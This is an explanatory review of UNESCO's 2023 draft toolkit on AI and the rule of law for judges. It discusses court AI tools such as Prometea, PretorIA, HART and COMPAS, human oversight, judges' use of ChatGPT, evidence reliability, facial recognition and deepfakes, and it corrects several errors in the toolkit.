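# UNESCO's Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary

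## What the toolkit is and where it came from

The *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary* (2023), by Stankovich, Feldfeber and colleagues, is a free training manual on artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for judges, prosecutors, state attorneys, public lawyers, law faculties and judicial training institutes. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued it as an interim draft for piloting. These readers may encounter AI when their own court buys or builds a system, for instance to sort appeals or transcribe hearings, or when they handle a case in which someone else's system made a disputed decision or produced the evidence.

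By the end of the manual, readers should be able to define AI, recognise bias in algorithms, explain how AI affects rights such as privacy and a fair trial, and discuss the case law. They should also be able to use tools such as UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a questionnaire on the likely effects of an AI system. The manual assumes no technical training and starts with spam filters and customer-service chatbots. Its examples come from many countries, and in some exercises participants work out how their own national law would treat a case.

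### Authors, funding and edition

Miriam Stankovich, a digital policy specialist at the Center for Digital Acceleration in Bethesda, Maryland, is the lead author. Ivana Feldfeber, Yasmín Quiroga and Marianela Ciolfi Felice, all connected with the organisation DataGénero, wrote the section on AI bias and gender equality. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria wrote the section on African judiciaries and was also one of four academic advisers.

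Seven UNESCO reviewers and 29 outside reviewers commented on the text. The outside reviewers were mostly university scholars, practising lawyers and policy researchers, more than half of them at Indian institutions and firms. Only two were sitting judges, one from the Supreme Court of Senegal and one from a court of first instance in Granada, Spain. That is a small number for a manual intended primarily for judges, although UNESCO also organised pilot workshops.

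The toolkit's gender section presents AymurAI, software that extracts data on gender-based violence from court rulings, and reports its use at Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires. Quiroga, one of the toolkit's authors, is secretary of that court, so the passage is an insider's description. Trainers who want an evaluation will need another source.

The European Commission funded the toolkit through a project to help states carry out UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation is an official UNESCO text, but according to a notice at the front of the toolkit, the opinions in it are its authors' own and do not commit UNESCO.

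The draft is visibly unfinished. UNESCO planned to publish the toolkit in 2024, and the space for the book number is blank. Some footnotes in the English text contain Spanish phrases, one table repeats an entry, and an exercise refers readers to Module 4 for a principle that Module 1 explains. The GCED Clearinghouse, an online library of teaching materials, lists the work as Stankovich (2023), *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary*, with 212 pages. A parallel entry with the same title, under UNESCO (2023), lists its languages as English, French and Spanish.

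This account relies on the 2023 draft; a final edition may exist, but none was found. UNESCO still draws on the toolkit in a newer course directed by two Oxford professors, according to eucrim's *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that UNESCO launched separate guidelines for courts, containing 15 principles, on 4 December 2025.

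### From the Recommendation to the toolkit

UNESCO's Judges' Initiative, a training programme for judicial staff, began in 2014 with freedom of expression, access to information and the safety of journalists. The Recommendation gave UNESCO a reason to add AI. In paragraph 63, UNESCO calls on member states to "enhance the capacity of the judiciary to make decisions related to AI systems". In the same paragraph, it calls for safeguards for human rights, judicial independence and human oversight when courts use AI themselves.

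Two surveys followed in 2022. In the first, on AI needs in Africa, 90% of 32 countries asked for help in building the judiciary's capacity on AI. The second covered judicial actors in 100 countries and, according to UNESCO's summary, pointed to a need for better understanding of AI in the administration of justice. Both are evidence of demand, but the second is hard to assess because Stankovich and colleagues give no number of respondents in their summary. It also appears to be the worldwide survey of Judges' Initiative alumni described in the foreword, and people who have already taken UNESCO courses are more likely than other judges to want another.

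In 2022, before the toolkit, UNESCO launched an online course in seven languages with The Future Society, the National Judicial College and Cetic.br. The Paris Peace Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2022) named a "Global Training Toolkit" as a next step. People from all three of UNESCO's course partners later reviewed the draft toolkit.

The toolkit has a wider scope than the course. According to the course leaflet, UNESCO's *MOOC on Artificial Intelligence the Rule of Law* (2022), the course did not consider how AI affects substantive law or whether legal doctrine has to change. The toolkit covers both in part, with exercises on liability for harm and on whether copyright exceptions cover the training of AI models.

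### How the Recommendation's principles fared

The Recommendation does not bind courts. UNESCO asks states in the preamble to apply it "on a voluntary basis", and Stankovich and colleagues also write on page 89 that ethics frameworks of this kind lack the force of law. A judge can cite it to show what governments have agreed on, but the rule that decides a case has to come from a statute, constitution, treaty or other binding source.

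The Recommendation's influence on the toolkit is clearest in a table of ethics principles on pages 90 and 91. The Recommendation has ten principles and the table has nine rows. This is not a copying error, because the toolkit presents the nine as key principles of AI ethics in general. But the chapter centres on the Recommendation, so a reader could easily mistake the table for a list of the Recommendation's own principles.

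| Principle in the Recommendation | Closest row in the toolkit | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | None | Only the prevention of harm survives, under safety |
| Safety and security | Safety and robustness | Little change |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and bias | Little change |
| Sustainability | Social, environmental and economic impacts | The explanation covers jobs, inequality and access to AI, but not the environment |
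| Right to privacy and data protection | Privacy and data protection | Little change |
| Human oversight and determination | Human autonomy and oversight | No rule against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | No statement that people should know when an algorithm informed a decision |
| Responsibility and accountability | Accountability and responsibility | Little change |
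| Awareness and literacy | None | No equivalent, though the whole manual serves this aim |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | Collaboration and multidisciplinary approaches | Nothing on adapting governance as technology changes |

The remaining row, on inclusiveness and diversity, comes from the Recommendation's list of values, which UNESCO sets out before the principles.

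The most serious loss from the Recommendation is its proportionality requirement. Under paragraph 26, anyone who chooses an AI system should be able to justify the choice. The method must be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, must not violate human rights, and must suit the context and rest on rigorous science. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should also assess whether adopting AI is appropriate at all before they ask which method to use. A court with a backlog, for example, should consider whether more clerks or a simpler form would be enough before it compares AI products.

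The idea does appear elsewhere in the toolkit. On page 18, Stankovich and colleagues say training should build the ability to judge whether systems "should even be deployed in the first place". On page 89, they adopt UNESCO's description of ethics as a basis on which societies can accept or reject AI. Module 3 includes a Dutch ruling that stopped a welfare-fraud system partly because the state's measures were disproportionate. A fuller treatment would belong in Module 4, on human rights. However, a trainer who teaches ethics from the table alone will skip whether a system should be deployed at all, which is the question a court should ask first.

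### How the manual is laid out

The four modules fill 170 pages, and the emphasis is on law. Module 1, on how AI works, has 30 pages, including short sections on human supervision and cybersecurity. Module 2 has 34 pages on the uses of AI in courts, with case studies from countries such as Brazil, Singapore, Argentina, Colombia and India. Module 3 has 40 pages on ethics, bias, transparency, facial recognition and deepfakes (fabricated or altered audio, video and images). Module 4 is the longest, at 66 pages. Most of it covers individual rights that AI can affect, and the rest compares approaches to regulation.

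Each module ends with group activities and a reading list, which has 26 entries in Module 1 and 17 in Module 2. The chapters contain more activities, including videos, discussion questions and hypothetical cases, such as one about a company whose hiring algorithm learns from a decade of biased decisions. After the modules, the toolkit has a short user guide and three annexes: a summary of the Ethical Impact Assessment, further activities and a template for a training agenda.

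The toolkit covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code, only briefly, partly because it was written only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Module 2 has about six pages on it, two of them on copyright. Module 1, the introductory module, has no section on it, so a course that uses only that module will leave out the systems that judges and lawyers are now most likely to have tried themselves.

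### The technical ideas a reader needs

The basic distinction in Module 1 is between systems that follow rules and systems that learn. In a rule-based or "expert" system, a person writes out every step as "if this, then that". The toolkit's example is a system that decides whether someone may vote by checking whether the person is over 18 and a citizen. Anyone can trace the answer back to the rule that produced it, and a lawyer can build such a system without writing code. Its weakness is that it can't handle situations nobody wrote a rule for.

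In machine learning, developers supply examples and the system finds a pattern in them. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, they collect many pictures, label each one "cat" or "dog", and let the program adjust until its answers match the labels. They then test it before putting it to use. Some methods need no labels and group similar items, as in software that sorts documents for a lawsuit.

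Stankovich and colleagues add a "third wave" of systems that respond to context and explain their decisions, an idea they take from a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office. This category is better read as a hope than as a description of current products. Language models such as ChatGPT are machine-learning systems, and a fluent explanation from one doesn't prove how it reached its answer.

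The draft is inconsistent on whether systems keep learning once they are in use. On page 28 it correctly says that some algorithms learn continuously while others change only when a programmer intervenes, but on page 39 it says that complex AI systems in general "evolve and learn continuously". The difference matters in court because an expert can check a risk score from a fixed model by running the same version on the same facts. If the model has changed since the decision, the court needs a record of the earlier version.

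A system learns from examples called *training data*, and it can learn the wrong lesson from them. In an experiment that the toolkit describes, researchers at the University of Washington deliberately built a flawed program to separate huskies from wolves. Most of the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow, so the program learned to look for snow and labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Police records present a similar problem because they show where officers made arrests, which is not the same as where people committed crimes.

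*Algorithmic decision-making* means using an algorithm's output to make a decision. The term covers both simple formulas and machine learning, whether software issues a benefits decision alone or a judge reads a risk score before ruling on bail. Legal rules can be narrower. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

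A *black box* is a system whose workings people cannot understand or whose outputs they cannot explain. The cause may be technical, when the model combines too many factors for anyone to follow, or legal, when a company claims the method as a trade secret. Trade secrecy then hides even a simple formula from the person it affects. Disclosure can remove the secrecy, but the source code of a very complex model may explain little.

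A model can be accurate without being opaque. Stankovich and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Angelino and colleagues that uses a few rules on age, sex and past offences to predict whether someone will be re-arrested within two years. In Broward County, Florida, it was as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk-assessment tool that US courts use.

The toolkit defines *AI bias* as a systematic difference in how algorithms treat some people, groups or objects compared with others. It describes several sources of bias. A sample may leave people out, as when a facial recognition system learns mainly from photographs of white men. Labels may be inconsistent, or developers may measure the wrong thing, such as doctor visits instead of symptoms. Even a representative sample can reproduce past discrimination, because it accurately records an unequal world. Removing race from the data may not help if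 postal codes reveal much the same information, a problem known as proxy discrimination.

The toolkit presents a 2016 study from Oakland, California, as an example of bias in facial recognition, but the study was about predictive policing. Surveys showed that drug use was spread evenly across racial groups, while the algorithm's predictions were concentrated in mainly African American neighbourhoods.

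The Global Toolkit also classifies automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, as a type of AI bias. Automation bias fits the toolkit's definition poorly, since the fault lies with the person reading the output. Better training data will not remove it, and a more accurate system may make it worse by giving people fewer reasons to check.

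## Deciding whether a court should use an AI system

A court considering an AI system should first define the task, then find out what the tool does, what could go wrong and who will check its output. Module 2 of the toolkit covers each step, but it begins with the tools, so readers have to work out this order themselves.

### Tasks and tools

Stankovich and colleagues sort the uses of AI in courts into seven classes. The last column of the table below adds an example of what an error could lead to in each class.

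| Class of use | What the tool does | Example in Module 2 | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Groups files by subject or picks out relevant ones | CLAUDETTE, an experimental checker of consumer contracts | A relevant email stays unread |
| Prediction | Estimates how a court will decide | Split-Up, on dividing property after divorce in Australia | The estimate repeats unfair past divisions |
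| Risk assessment | Scores the chance that someone will reoffend or miss a court date | HART, used by police in Durham, England | A wrong score costs someone their freedom |
| Online dispute resolution | Guides people through a claim or proposes a settlement | Solution Explorer in British Columbia | Someone with a good claim gives up |
| Drafting | Writes or summarises text | ChatGPT | A ruling cites an invented case |
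| Translation and transcription | Converts speech or text | SUVAS, which translates Indian court decisions into nine languages | A misheard accent changes testimony |
| Case management | Files, sorts and assigns cases | Intelligent Trial 1.0 in Hebei, China | A case goes to the wrong judge |

Products in the same class can work differently. Among online dispute platforms, for example, Solution Explorer is an expert system that specialists built from interviews with lawyers, while many others contain no AI. A court should ask the supplier which parts of a product learn from data and whose data they use.

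A court also needs to measure the task before it looks at products. At Brazil's Supreme Court, staff spent about forty minutes deciding whether each appeal raised an issue of general importance, and more than 50,000 appeals arrived in 2018. That is over 33,000 hours of work a year, which is a good reason to consider a sorting tool such as the court's VICTOR system. But Stankovich and colleagues don't report VICTOR's error rate or how long the check takes now, so their account doesn't show whether the tool met the need.

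Page 57 of the toolkit wrongly credits the Université Catholique de Leuven with an algorithm that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. The study's leader, Nikolaos Aletras, worked at University College London, and the toolkit's own footnote links to that university's website, so someone apparently expanded "UCL" wrongly. The study's method matters more to a court. The researchers used text from judgments that the Court had already published, so the 79% is not a success rate for forecasting new cases.

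On page 62, the toolkit presents Split-Up as a system that Australian judges use. Its only source is a 1995 conference paper by Zeleznikow and Stranieri, which cannot show what judges were doing in 2023. Without better evidence, trainers should call Split-Up a research prototype. They should also check whether MyLawBC, a Canadian platform, is still running. The toolkit describes it in the present tense, but the web address in the footnote contains "retiring-mylawbc".

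### Weighing gains against harms

Table 3 of the toolkit, adapted from a 2021 United Nations Development Programme publication, lists positive and negative effects of AI under five headings. For judicial work, the gains are faster research and drafting and less repetitive labour. The harms are embedded bias, reduced discretion and pressure on judges' independence, for instance when someone uses data to profile how individual judges rule. Under access to justice, AI may shorten timelines and reveal bias against vulnerable groups, but parties without reliable electricity, internet or hardware may not benefit.

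The toolkit's headings on privacy and data ownership are the most useful for procurement. Automatic security protocols may protect records, but a breach could still expose them. Combining court data can show gaps in services, but a private partner might gain access to personal information, or someone might use the data to target a group.

The rule-of-law entries are weaker. The Toolkit lists preventing powerful interests from capturing the justice system as a benefit of AI, but doesn't explain how AI would do this. The opposite is at least as plausible where one company owns the software. The harms under the same heading include election disinformation and deepfakes, which will exist whether or not a court uses an AI system.

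Stankovich and colleagues don't say how large the effects are or which tools have them. A court therefore has to go through the table with a specific product in mind. Translation software, for example, poses little threat to judicial discretion but may send confidential files to an outside company.

### Prometea, PretorIA and HART

Prometea is a drafting system that the prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires began developing in 2017. A user speaks or types to it and can produce a legal opinion by answering about five questions. The system checks deadlines, looks for earlier cases that match the new one, and proposes the same solution in a draft the user can edit. It generates some other documents without human involvement.

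Prometea cut the handling of a tender process from 90 minutes to one minute and trial preparation from 167 days to 38. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026) attributes these figures to a 2020 study by the Inter-American Development Bank. The figures measure only speed, so they don't show how often staff corrected a draft or how often the system matched cases that differed in some important respect. Prometea also bases its proposals on earlier solutions, so it will repeat a solution that was wrong.

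The toolkit also states, on page 55, that tax prosecutors in Buenos Aires use AI to write court rulings, but judges write rulings and prosecutors write opinions. Prometea's current status is unclear. Universidad del Rosario gives no results later than 2020, and Digital Watch reports that AI-assisted legal tools raised case processing in Argentina by nearly 300% but does not name them.

**PretorIA.** Colombia's Constitutional Court announced a pilot of Prometea in early 2019. The Court has nine judges. It receives every ruling in the country on a *tutela*, a claim people bring to protect their constitutional rights, and selects some for review. About 2,400 rulings arrived each day in 2019, and in February 2026 the Court's president put the daily number at 5,000.

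Academics and civil society groups objected that Prometea was opaque. Stankovich and colleagues considered privacy the most serious problem, because software developers might see files about children or victims of sexual offences. The Court put the pilot on hold and released PretorIA in mid-2020. Instead of neural networks, PretorIA uses topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts documents by the words that tend to occur together in them. Derechos Digitales' *IA e inclusión* explains that PretorIA labels *tutela* rulings using categories that the Court's own staff defined. The toolkit describes PretorIA as helping to select "legal guardians" (p. 55), which is almost certainly a mistranslation, since *tutela* can also mean guardianship.

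The redesign addressed only part of the criticism, because a more explainable model helps people understand a label but does not limit who can read the files. The toolkit's claim that PretorIA "can be completely explained" also rests on a 2019 article that predates the tool's release. An article from Universidad del Rosario still describes a dark box in which people cannot see the whole process. The university's law dean, Erick Rincón Cárdenas, says that PretorIA supports an administrative step and does not replace the judge. That is true of the final choice, but with 5,000 rulings a day, a missing label could mean that no judge ever looks at a case. The university's article lists PretorIA among Colombia's judicial AI projects in 2026 but gives no figures on its use or accuracy.

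Durham police used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to classify people they had arrested as being at high, medium or low risk of reoffending. The model used more than thirty characteristics, including criminal history and social background. People classified as medium risk, but not those classified as high risk, could enter a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it.

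Stankovich and colleagues criticise HART because its designers made it err towards finding people ineligible for rehabilitation. They argue that doubt should favour the defendant. Strictly, that rule concerns proof of guilt, and HART did not decide guilt. Their objection still matters because wrongly excluding someone from rehabilitation could lead to a criminal record.

Durham police stopped using HART in 2021, though the toolkit says that Durham "uses" it. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* reports that officers had assessed 12,200 people by then, and that 3,292 of some 22,000 assessments gave a high-risk result. HART's data included commercial postcode profiles with labels such as "Asian Heritage", which could clearly lead to proxy discrimination. A 2017 study of HART had warned of a feedback loop in which more policing in high-risk postcodes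 would produce more arrests there, and those arrests would shape later versions of the model.

HART was right in only 53.8% of its forecasts, but Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that it did slightly better overall than custody sergeants in a two-year pilot. A random choice among HART's three categories would be right only about a third of the time, so Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, is a little unfair in comparing its accuracy to flipping a coin.

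Durham police said they ended the HART project because constantly updating the model to meet ethical and legal standards took too many resources. Courts usually consider AI to save money, so they should budget for this maintenance from the start. They should also ask for more than one measure of success, because a good result on one doesn't show how a system performs on the others. The published case for Prometea rests on speed, the case for PretorIA on explainability, and the case for HART on accuracy.

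### Who checks the output

Module 1 describes three degrees of human oversight, taken from Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. With a *human in the loop*, a person monitors the system and makes every final decision. With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by itself but a supervisor can take over, as a driver can leave a GPS route. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody intervenes. The toolkit's example is Mayhem, a program that finds and repairs software flaws on its own.

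The toolkit's advice on how much human oversight an AI system needs is inconsistent. On page 43, Stankovich and colleagues say there should always be a human in the loop, but on the next page they say the degree of oversight should depend on the use, the opacity of the algorithm and the effect on human rights. They also quote a European Commission expert group that considers human intervention in every decision cycle often "neither possible nor desirable". A sensible reading is that a judge must make any decision about a party's rights, while lighter supervision may be enough for a system that assigns hearing rooms.

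The toolkit also acknowledges that automation bias limits what a human in the loop can achieve, especially when people can't understand how an algorithm reached its answer. Stankovich and colleagues call this bias a major threat to the administration of justice. They advise individuals to watch how they rely on automated systems and to question their own prejudices. This advice is unlikely to be enough, because they also say the bias is often unconscious.

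The Toolkit proposes that a judge who departs from an automated suggestion should not face any reprisal, inspection or disciplinary measure. Courts could also ensure that judges have enough time to review each suggestion. If a manager expects a judge to approve forty drafts in a morning, the judge is formally free to disagree but has no time to find a reason to.

The toolkit's passages on automation bias cite no experiments on how often human reviewers catch machine errors. The Durham pilot compared officers' forecasts with HART's, which shows who predicted better but not whether an officer who saw a wrong score would have corrected it. Before buying a system, a court can test this by giving staff a set of closed cases, inserting some deliberately wrong outputs and counting how many they correct. A second group should handle the same cases without the tool, because reviewers who catch most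 of the planted errors may still do worse than people working without it.

### The Ethical Impact Assessment, applied to one tool

UNESCO designed its Ethical Impact Assessment mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. Annex I of the toolkit summarises it in two pages and links to the full questionnaire. The first part, on scoping, covers the basic facts about the system, whether automation is the best solution, who is on the project team and how the team will involve the people affected. The second part goes through the principles of UNESCO's Recommendation. For each one, the team asks whether procedural safeguards are sufficient and what good or bad effects may follow. The team does some of the work before deployment and some after.

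Suppose a housing court receives 200 eviction appeals a week. Clerks read them in order of arrival, and some families lose their homes before anyone reads their appeal. A company offers software that marks appeals as urgent or ordinary, based on five years of clerks' decisions.

At the scoping stage, the court should try to solve the problem without AI. For example, adding a box for the eviction date to the appeal form would let clerks sort most cases with a spreadsheet. But if a third of appellants send letters instead of the form, the court might continue considering an AI system, with a clerk, a judge and a technician on the team, and consult both tenants' and landlords' groups.

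To assess fairness, the team would ask whether past clerks gave priority to well-written letters. If so, the software will have learned to do the same, which disadvantages people who write in a second language. A suitable safeguard is to compare the share of urgent cases the software misses in each language group. To protect privacy, the team would forbid the company to reuse the letters, which describe illnesses and children. Privacy was also the problem in the Prometea pilot in Colombia.

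Human oversight needs particular care here because clerks will naturally check the appeals marked urgent, but the dangerous mistakes are in the ordinary pile. The court should have someone read a random sample from that pile every day. For transparency, it should tell appellants that software sorts their letters and give them a quick way to ask for a second look. For accountability, it should name an official with the power to switch the software off. Before the launch, the team should also decide what result would end the project, such as the tool missing more urgent cases than the clerks did.

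Annex II adds an 18-question AI mapping questionnaire, taken from a 2020 report on Brazilian courts. It is quicker to complete and includes useful questions, such as whether non-technical staff can explain how the tool turns inputs into outputs, but none cover the tool's error rate or who reviews its results. One question refers to "the General Data Protection Law", apparently Brazil's, so courts elsewhere should substitute their own.

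### Judges who use chatbots on their own

All of this assumes that a court decides whether to use an AI system, but a judge with a browser can use a chatbot without any such decision. In January 2023, a Colombian judge disclosed using ChatGPT to help with a ruling on whether an insurer should pay all the costs of an autistic child's treatment. Ten days later, another Colombian judge used it to plan a hearing in the metaverse, a shared virtual space. By late March, a judge in Peru had used it in the reasoning of an appeal decision, and a magistrate in Mexico had used it to illustrate arguments in a hearing. Stankovich and colleagues also mention a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India who consulted ChatGPT about existing case law.

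They identify three main risks of generative AI for courts:

- **Use beyond the intended purpose.** A court may approve a tool for translating orders, and staff may then start asking it for legal advice. Even if the new use is lawful, the tool may need further training on relevant data.
- **Hallucination.** A language model can present a false statement, such as an invented precedent, in convincing prose. The authors connect this with automation bias, since readers are more likely to accept an answer that sounds human.
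- **Intellectual property.** Developers may have trained the model on protected works without permission.

This list should include confidentiality, which is more pressing for a judge than copyright. The toolkit mentions confidentiality only elsewhere, including in a group exercise. In Colombian surveys of judicial staff described by Universidad del Rosario, 79% to 85% of respondents used free versions of AI tools, which raise concerns about personal data and confidential case information.

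The Colombian insurance case later reached the Constitutional Court, which decided it in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024). The appeal judge had put legal questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied the questions and answers into the ruling. The Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before using the chatbot. In its bulletin, the Corte Constitucional (2024) explained that the right to a lawful judge requires a human being, since Colombia's institutions do not provide for a machine judge. Judges may use AI if it doesn't replace their own reasoning, but they must be transparent about using it, take responsibility for its use and protect privacy.

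That outcome depended largely on the order of events, which is hard for an outsider to verify. A judge who reads a chatbot's answer first may honestly believe the conclusion was their own. Disclosure helps only if the judge records what they asked, what the system answered and how they checked the answer.

The Court also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the judiciary, to send the ruling to every judicial office (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). On 16 December 2024, the Consejo adopted national guidelines on AI in the courts and ordered training for judicial staff. It also published a manual on using AI.

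### What the 2025 Guidelines add

UNESCO's 2025 Guidelines turn much of the toolkit's general advice into recommendations for institutions and individual judges. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes recommendations for every stage from procurement and design to deployment and evaluation. The Guidelines' principles include auditability, security and human oversight. UNESCO offers the text as a reference for national and local rules, so a court still needs its own binding law.

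The Guidelines fill a gap in guidance on chatbots. According to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, they explain that language models combine words by probability and do not understand the legal meaning of a case. They also call for specific protection of confidential data when courts use outside providers, and rule out automated systems that have a "decisive influence" on judicial decisions. This test is stricter than requiring a human to sign the ruling, because a judge who always follows the system would fail it.

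Another recommendation is that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use AI. One reason is that 44% of the judicial operators who responded to UNESCO's survey already used AI tools, but only 9% had received training, according to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, an earlier account of the survey, reports that respondents mainly used AI to search for legal documents and draft text, and did not use it to make decisions. Since these are self-reports, a court can't assume that they describe its own staff.

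The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, goes further on control of the technology in its guidelines on generative AI for courts. The guidelines call for tools that suit judicial work and operate under public control, and they guarantee effective access to a human judge. Under that standard, a court could hardly let its judges rely on free consumer chatbots, even if they checked every answer.

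## Judging cases and evidence that involve AI

Judges also have to assess AI systems that others chose to use, such as an employer's rating formula or a police facial recognition search. They must ask what data the system used, whether its output is reliable enough to admit as evidence, whether the affected person can contest it, which right is at stake and who is liable. The toolkit has material on all five questions, but several of its case summaries are wrong or out of date.

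### What data did the system use?

The data checklist on pages 37 to 39 has eight headings and a few extra questions. Some headings, such as "Data infrastructure", which concerns investment in hardware and broadband, suit a ministry better than a court. The table below turns the headings more useful to a court into questions for the parties.

| Heading | Question for the parties | Why it matters |
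|---|---|---|
| Quality | What do the records actually measure? | A record of arrests is not a record of crimes |
| Accuracy | Who checked the entries about this person? | One wrong entry can change the result |
| Representativeness | Did the data include enough people like this one? | Automatic collection misses people without phones or internet access |
| Ownership | Who chose and labelled the examples? | These choices involve human judgment |
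| Storage | How old are the records? | Old data may be irrelevant or repeat a past mistake |
| Privacy | What legal basis was there for using the data? | Unlawful use may be a claim in itself |
| Extra questions | Has anyone audited the system? | An audit gives the court something to examine |

The checklist's advice on accuracy is confused. Stankovich and colleagues recommend "algorithmic disgorgement", which they describe as making developers remove illegally obtained data. This remedies unlawful collection but does not correct the data that remain. Disgorgement can also go further than they describe. According to their footnote, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete the facial recognition systems it had built from users' content.

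### Is the output admissible and reliable?

On page 74, Stankovich and colleagues say that courts need a reliable way to verify AI outputs, such as expert testimony or watermarks in images. They leave open whether the right witness is a software engineer, a data engineer or the company's chief executive. The answer depends on the dispute, since an engineer can explain how a program works, but someone who has tested it on independent data is better able to say how often it is wrong.

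Predictions of behaviour are especially hard to test. A court can compare a diagnostic tool's results with doctors' diagnoses, but if a judge jails someone because of a high risk score, nobody will learn whether that person would have reoffended if left free. Prison may also change how the person behaves after release.

The Global Toolkit expects courts to examine each AI application separately, because systems differ in purpose, method and data. It contrasts this with DNA analysis, which courts now generally accept. A ruling on one system can't prove another reliable, but courts can apply the same legal test to both. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), for instance, US federal judges consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it errs and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it.

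The toolkit includes an exercise on what level of certainty in an output would meet a standard such as "beyond a reasonable doubt". An accuracy figure alone isn't enough to decide this. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90% of guilty people and 90% of innocent people, and police use it to screen 10,000 people, of whom ten are guilty. It will flag nine guilty people and 999 innocent ones, so a flag is weak evidence against any one person.

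### A worked example: three rules and a secret score

The toolkit's best material for teaching reliability is the rule list for predicting re-arrest that Module 1 compares with COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give these rules, which the user applies in order:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
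2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

On page 42, the toolkit misstates the third rule as "three or more" past offences. This changes the prediction for a 24-year-old defendant with three past offences. He is too old for the first two rules and has too few offences for the third, so the correct list predicts no, but the toolkit's version would predict yes.

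Suppose a clerk has added another man's conviction to Daniel's record, so Daniel appears to have four priors and the prediction changes to yes. Daniel's lawyer can show the judge the correct record and reapply the rules in a minute. The lawyer can also ask what counts as a prior, since Angelino and colleagues refer to past crimes in one place and prior convictions in another.

A more basic challenge is to the choice of rules. The same researchers produced a second list that leaves out sex and predicts yes for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It is also about as accurate as COMPAS, but it predicts yes for Daniel even with his correct record, so his lawyer can fairly ask why his liberty should depend on which list the court bought.

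Daniel would find a COMPAS score much harder to challenge. COMPAS uses answers to more than 130 questions to produce a score from 1 to 10. He can correct a wrong answer if he gets to see it, but he can't work out how much the correction should change his score. He could also object to questions about things he didn't cause, such as whether a parent went to prison.

In the Broward County tests, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, so both were wrong about roughly one person in three. Angelino and colleagues also warn that their models are only predictive and don't account for the harm of a false alarm, so even an accurate list can't determine what sentence a judge should impose.

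An open model can still be unfair. Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants and missed it more often for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest age and criminal history as an explanation, since Black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. This explanation doesn't justify the gap, because the number of recorded crimes also depends on where police look.

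The toolkit reports that ProPublica, a journalists' organisation, found racial bias in COMPAS in 2016, and it quotes a published reply. It attributes the reply to Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, but the quotation comes from an article by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in the journal *Federal Probation*. Trainers should correct this, since participants will give the reply less weight if they think it came from a company defending its own product.

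### Facial recognition and deepfakes

Facial recognition software compares a face with those in a database and estimates how likely it is that two images show the same person. A "match" is therefore a person who looks similar. On page 116, the Toolkit cites error rates of 35% for darker-skinned women and 0% for lighter-skinned men. Those figures are for software that classifies faces by sex, so a lawyer can't present them as the error rate of a police search. The court needs test results for the software that police used, on images similar in quality to those in the case.

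*State v. Arteaga*, a New Jersey robbery case, shows how a weak match can come to look like stronger evidence. A first facial recognition search found no match. New York police then searched with stills from street cameras and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match", and two witnesses later picked him out of a photo line-up. The line-up doesn't independently confirm the search, because software that looks for similar faces tends to find someone a witness could mistake for the robber.

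Arteaga asked for details of the software, the original photo, any edits and the analyst who ran the search. The toolkit describes his appeal as pending, but the state's appeal court had already ruled in his favour in June 2023 and ordered disclosure.

Stankovich and colleagues go too far when they say on page 132 that such predictions have no probative value, because national law decides what weight a match can have. But their underlying caution that a match alone should not establish guilt is sound.

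Because of deepfakes, a judge may accept a fabricated recording, or a party may dismiss a genuine one as fake. The toolkit explains that *generative adversarial networks* produce convincing images by pairing two programs. One generates images, the other checks them for fakes, and the first improves until the second can no longer detect its fakes.

The toolkit advises courts to invest in forensic tools that detect material from these networks and from variational autoencoders, another type of generator. But one page earlier, it says that newer diffusion models produce better images. A court that followed the advice could buy tools that miss images from diffusion models.

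Detection software shouldn't be the only check. A court can also ask for the original file, the device that recorded it and a witness who was present. It can compare *hash values*, short codes computed from a file's contents. Matching codes show that the file hasn't changed since the first code was computed, but not that the original recording was genuine.

### Can the affected person contest the result?

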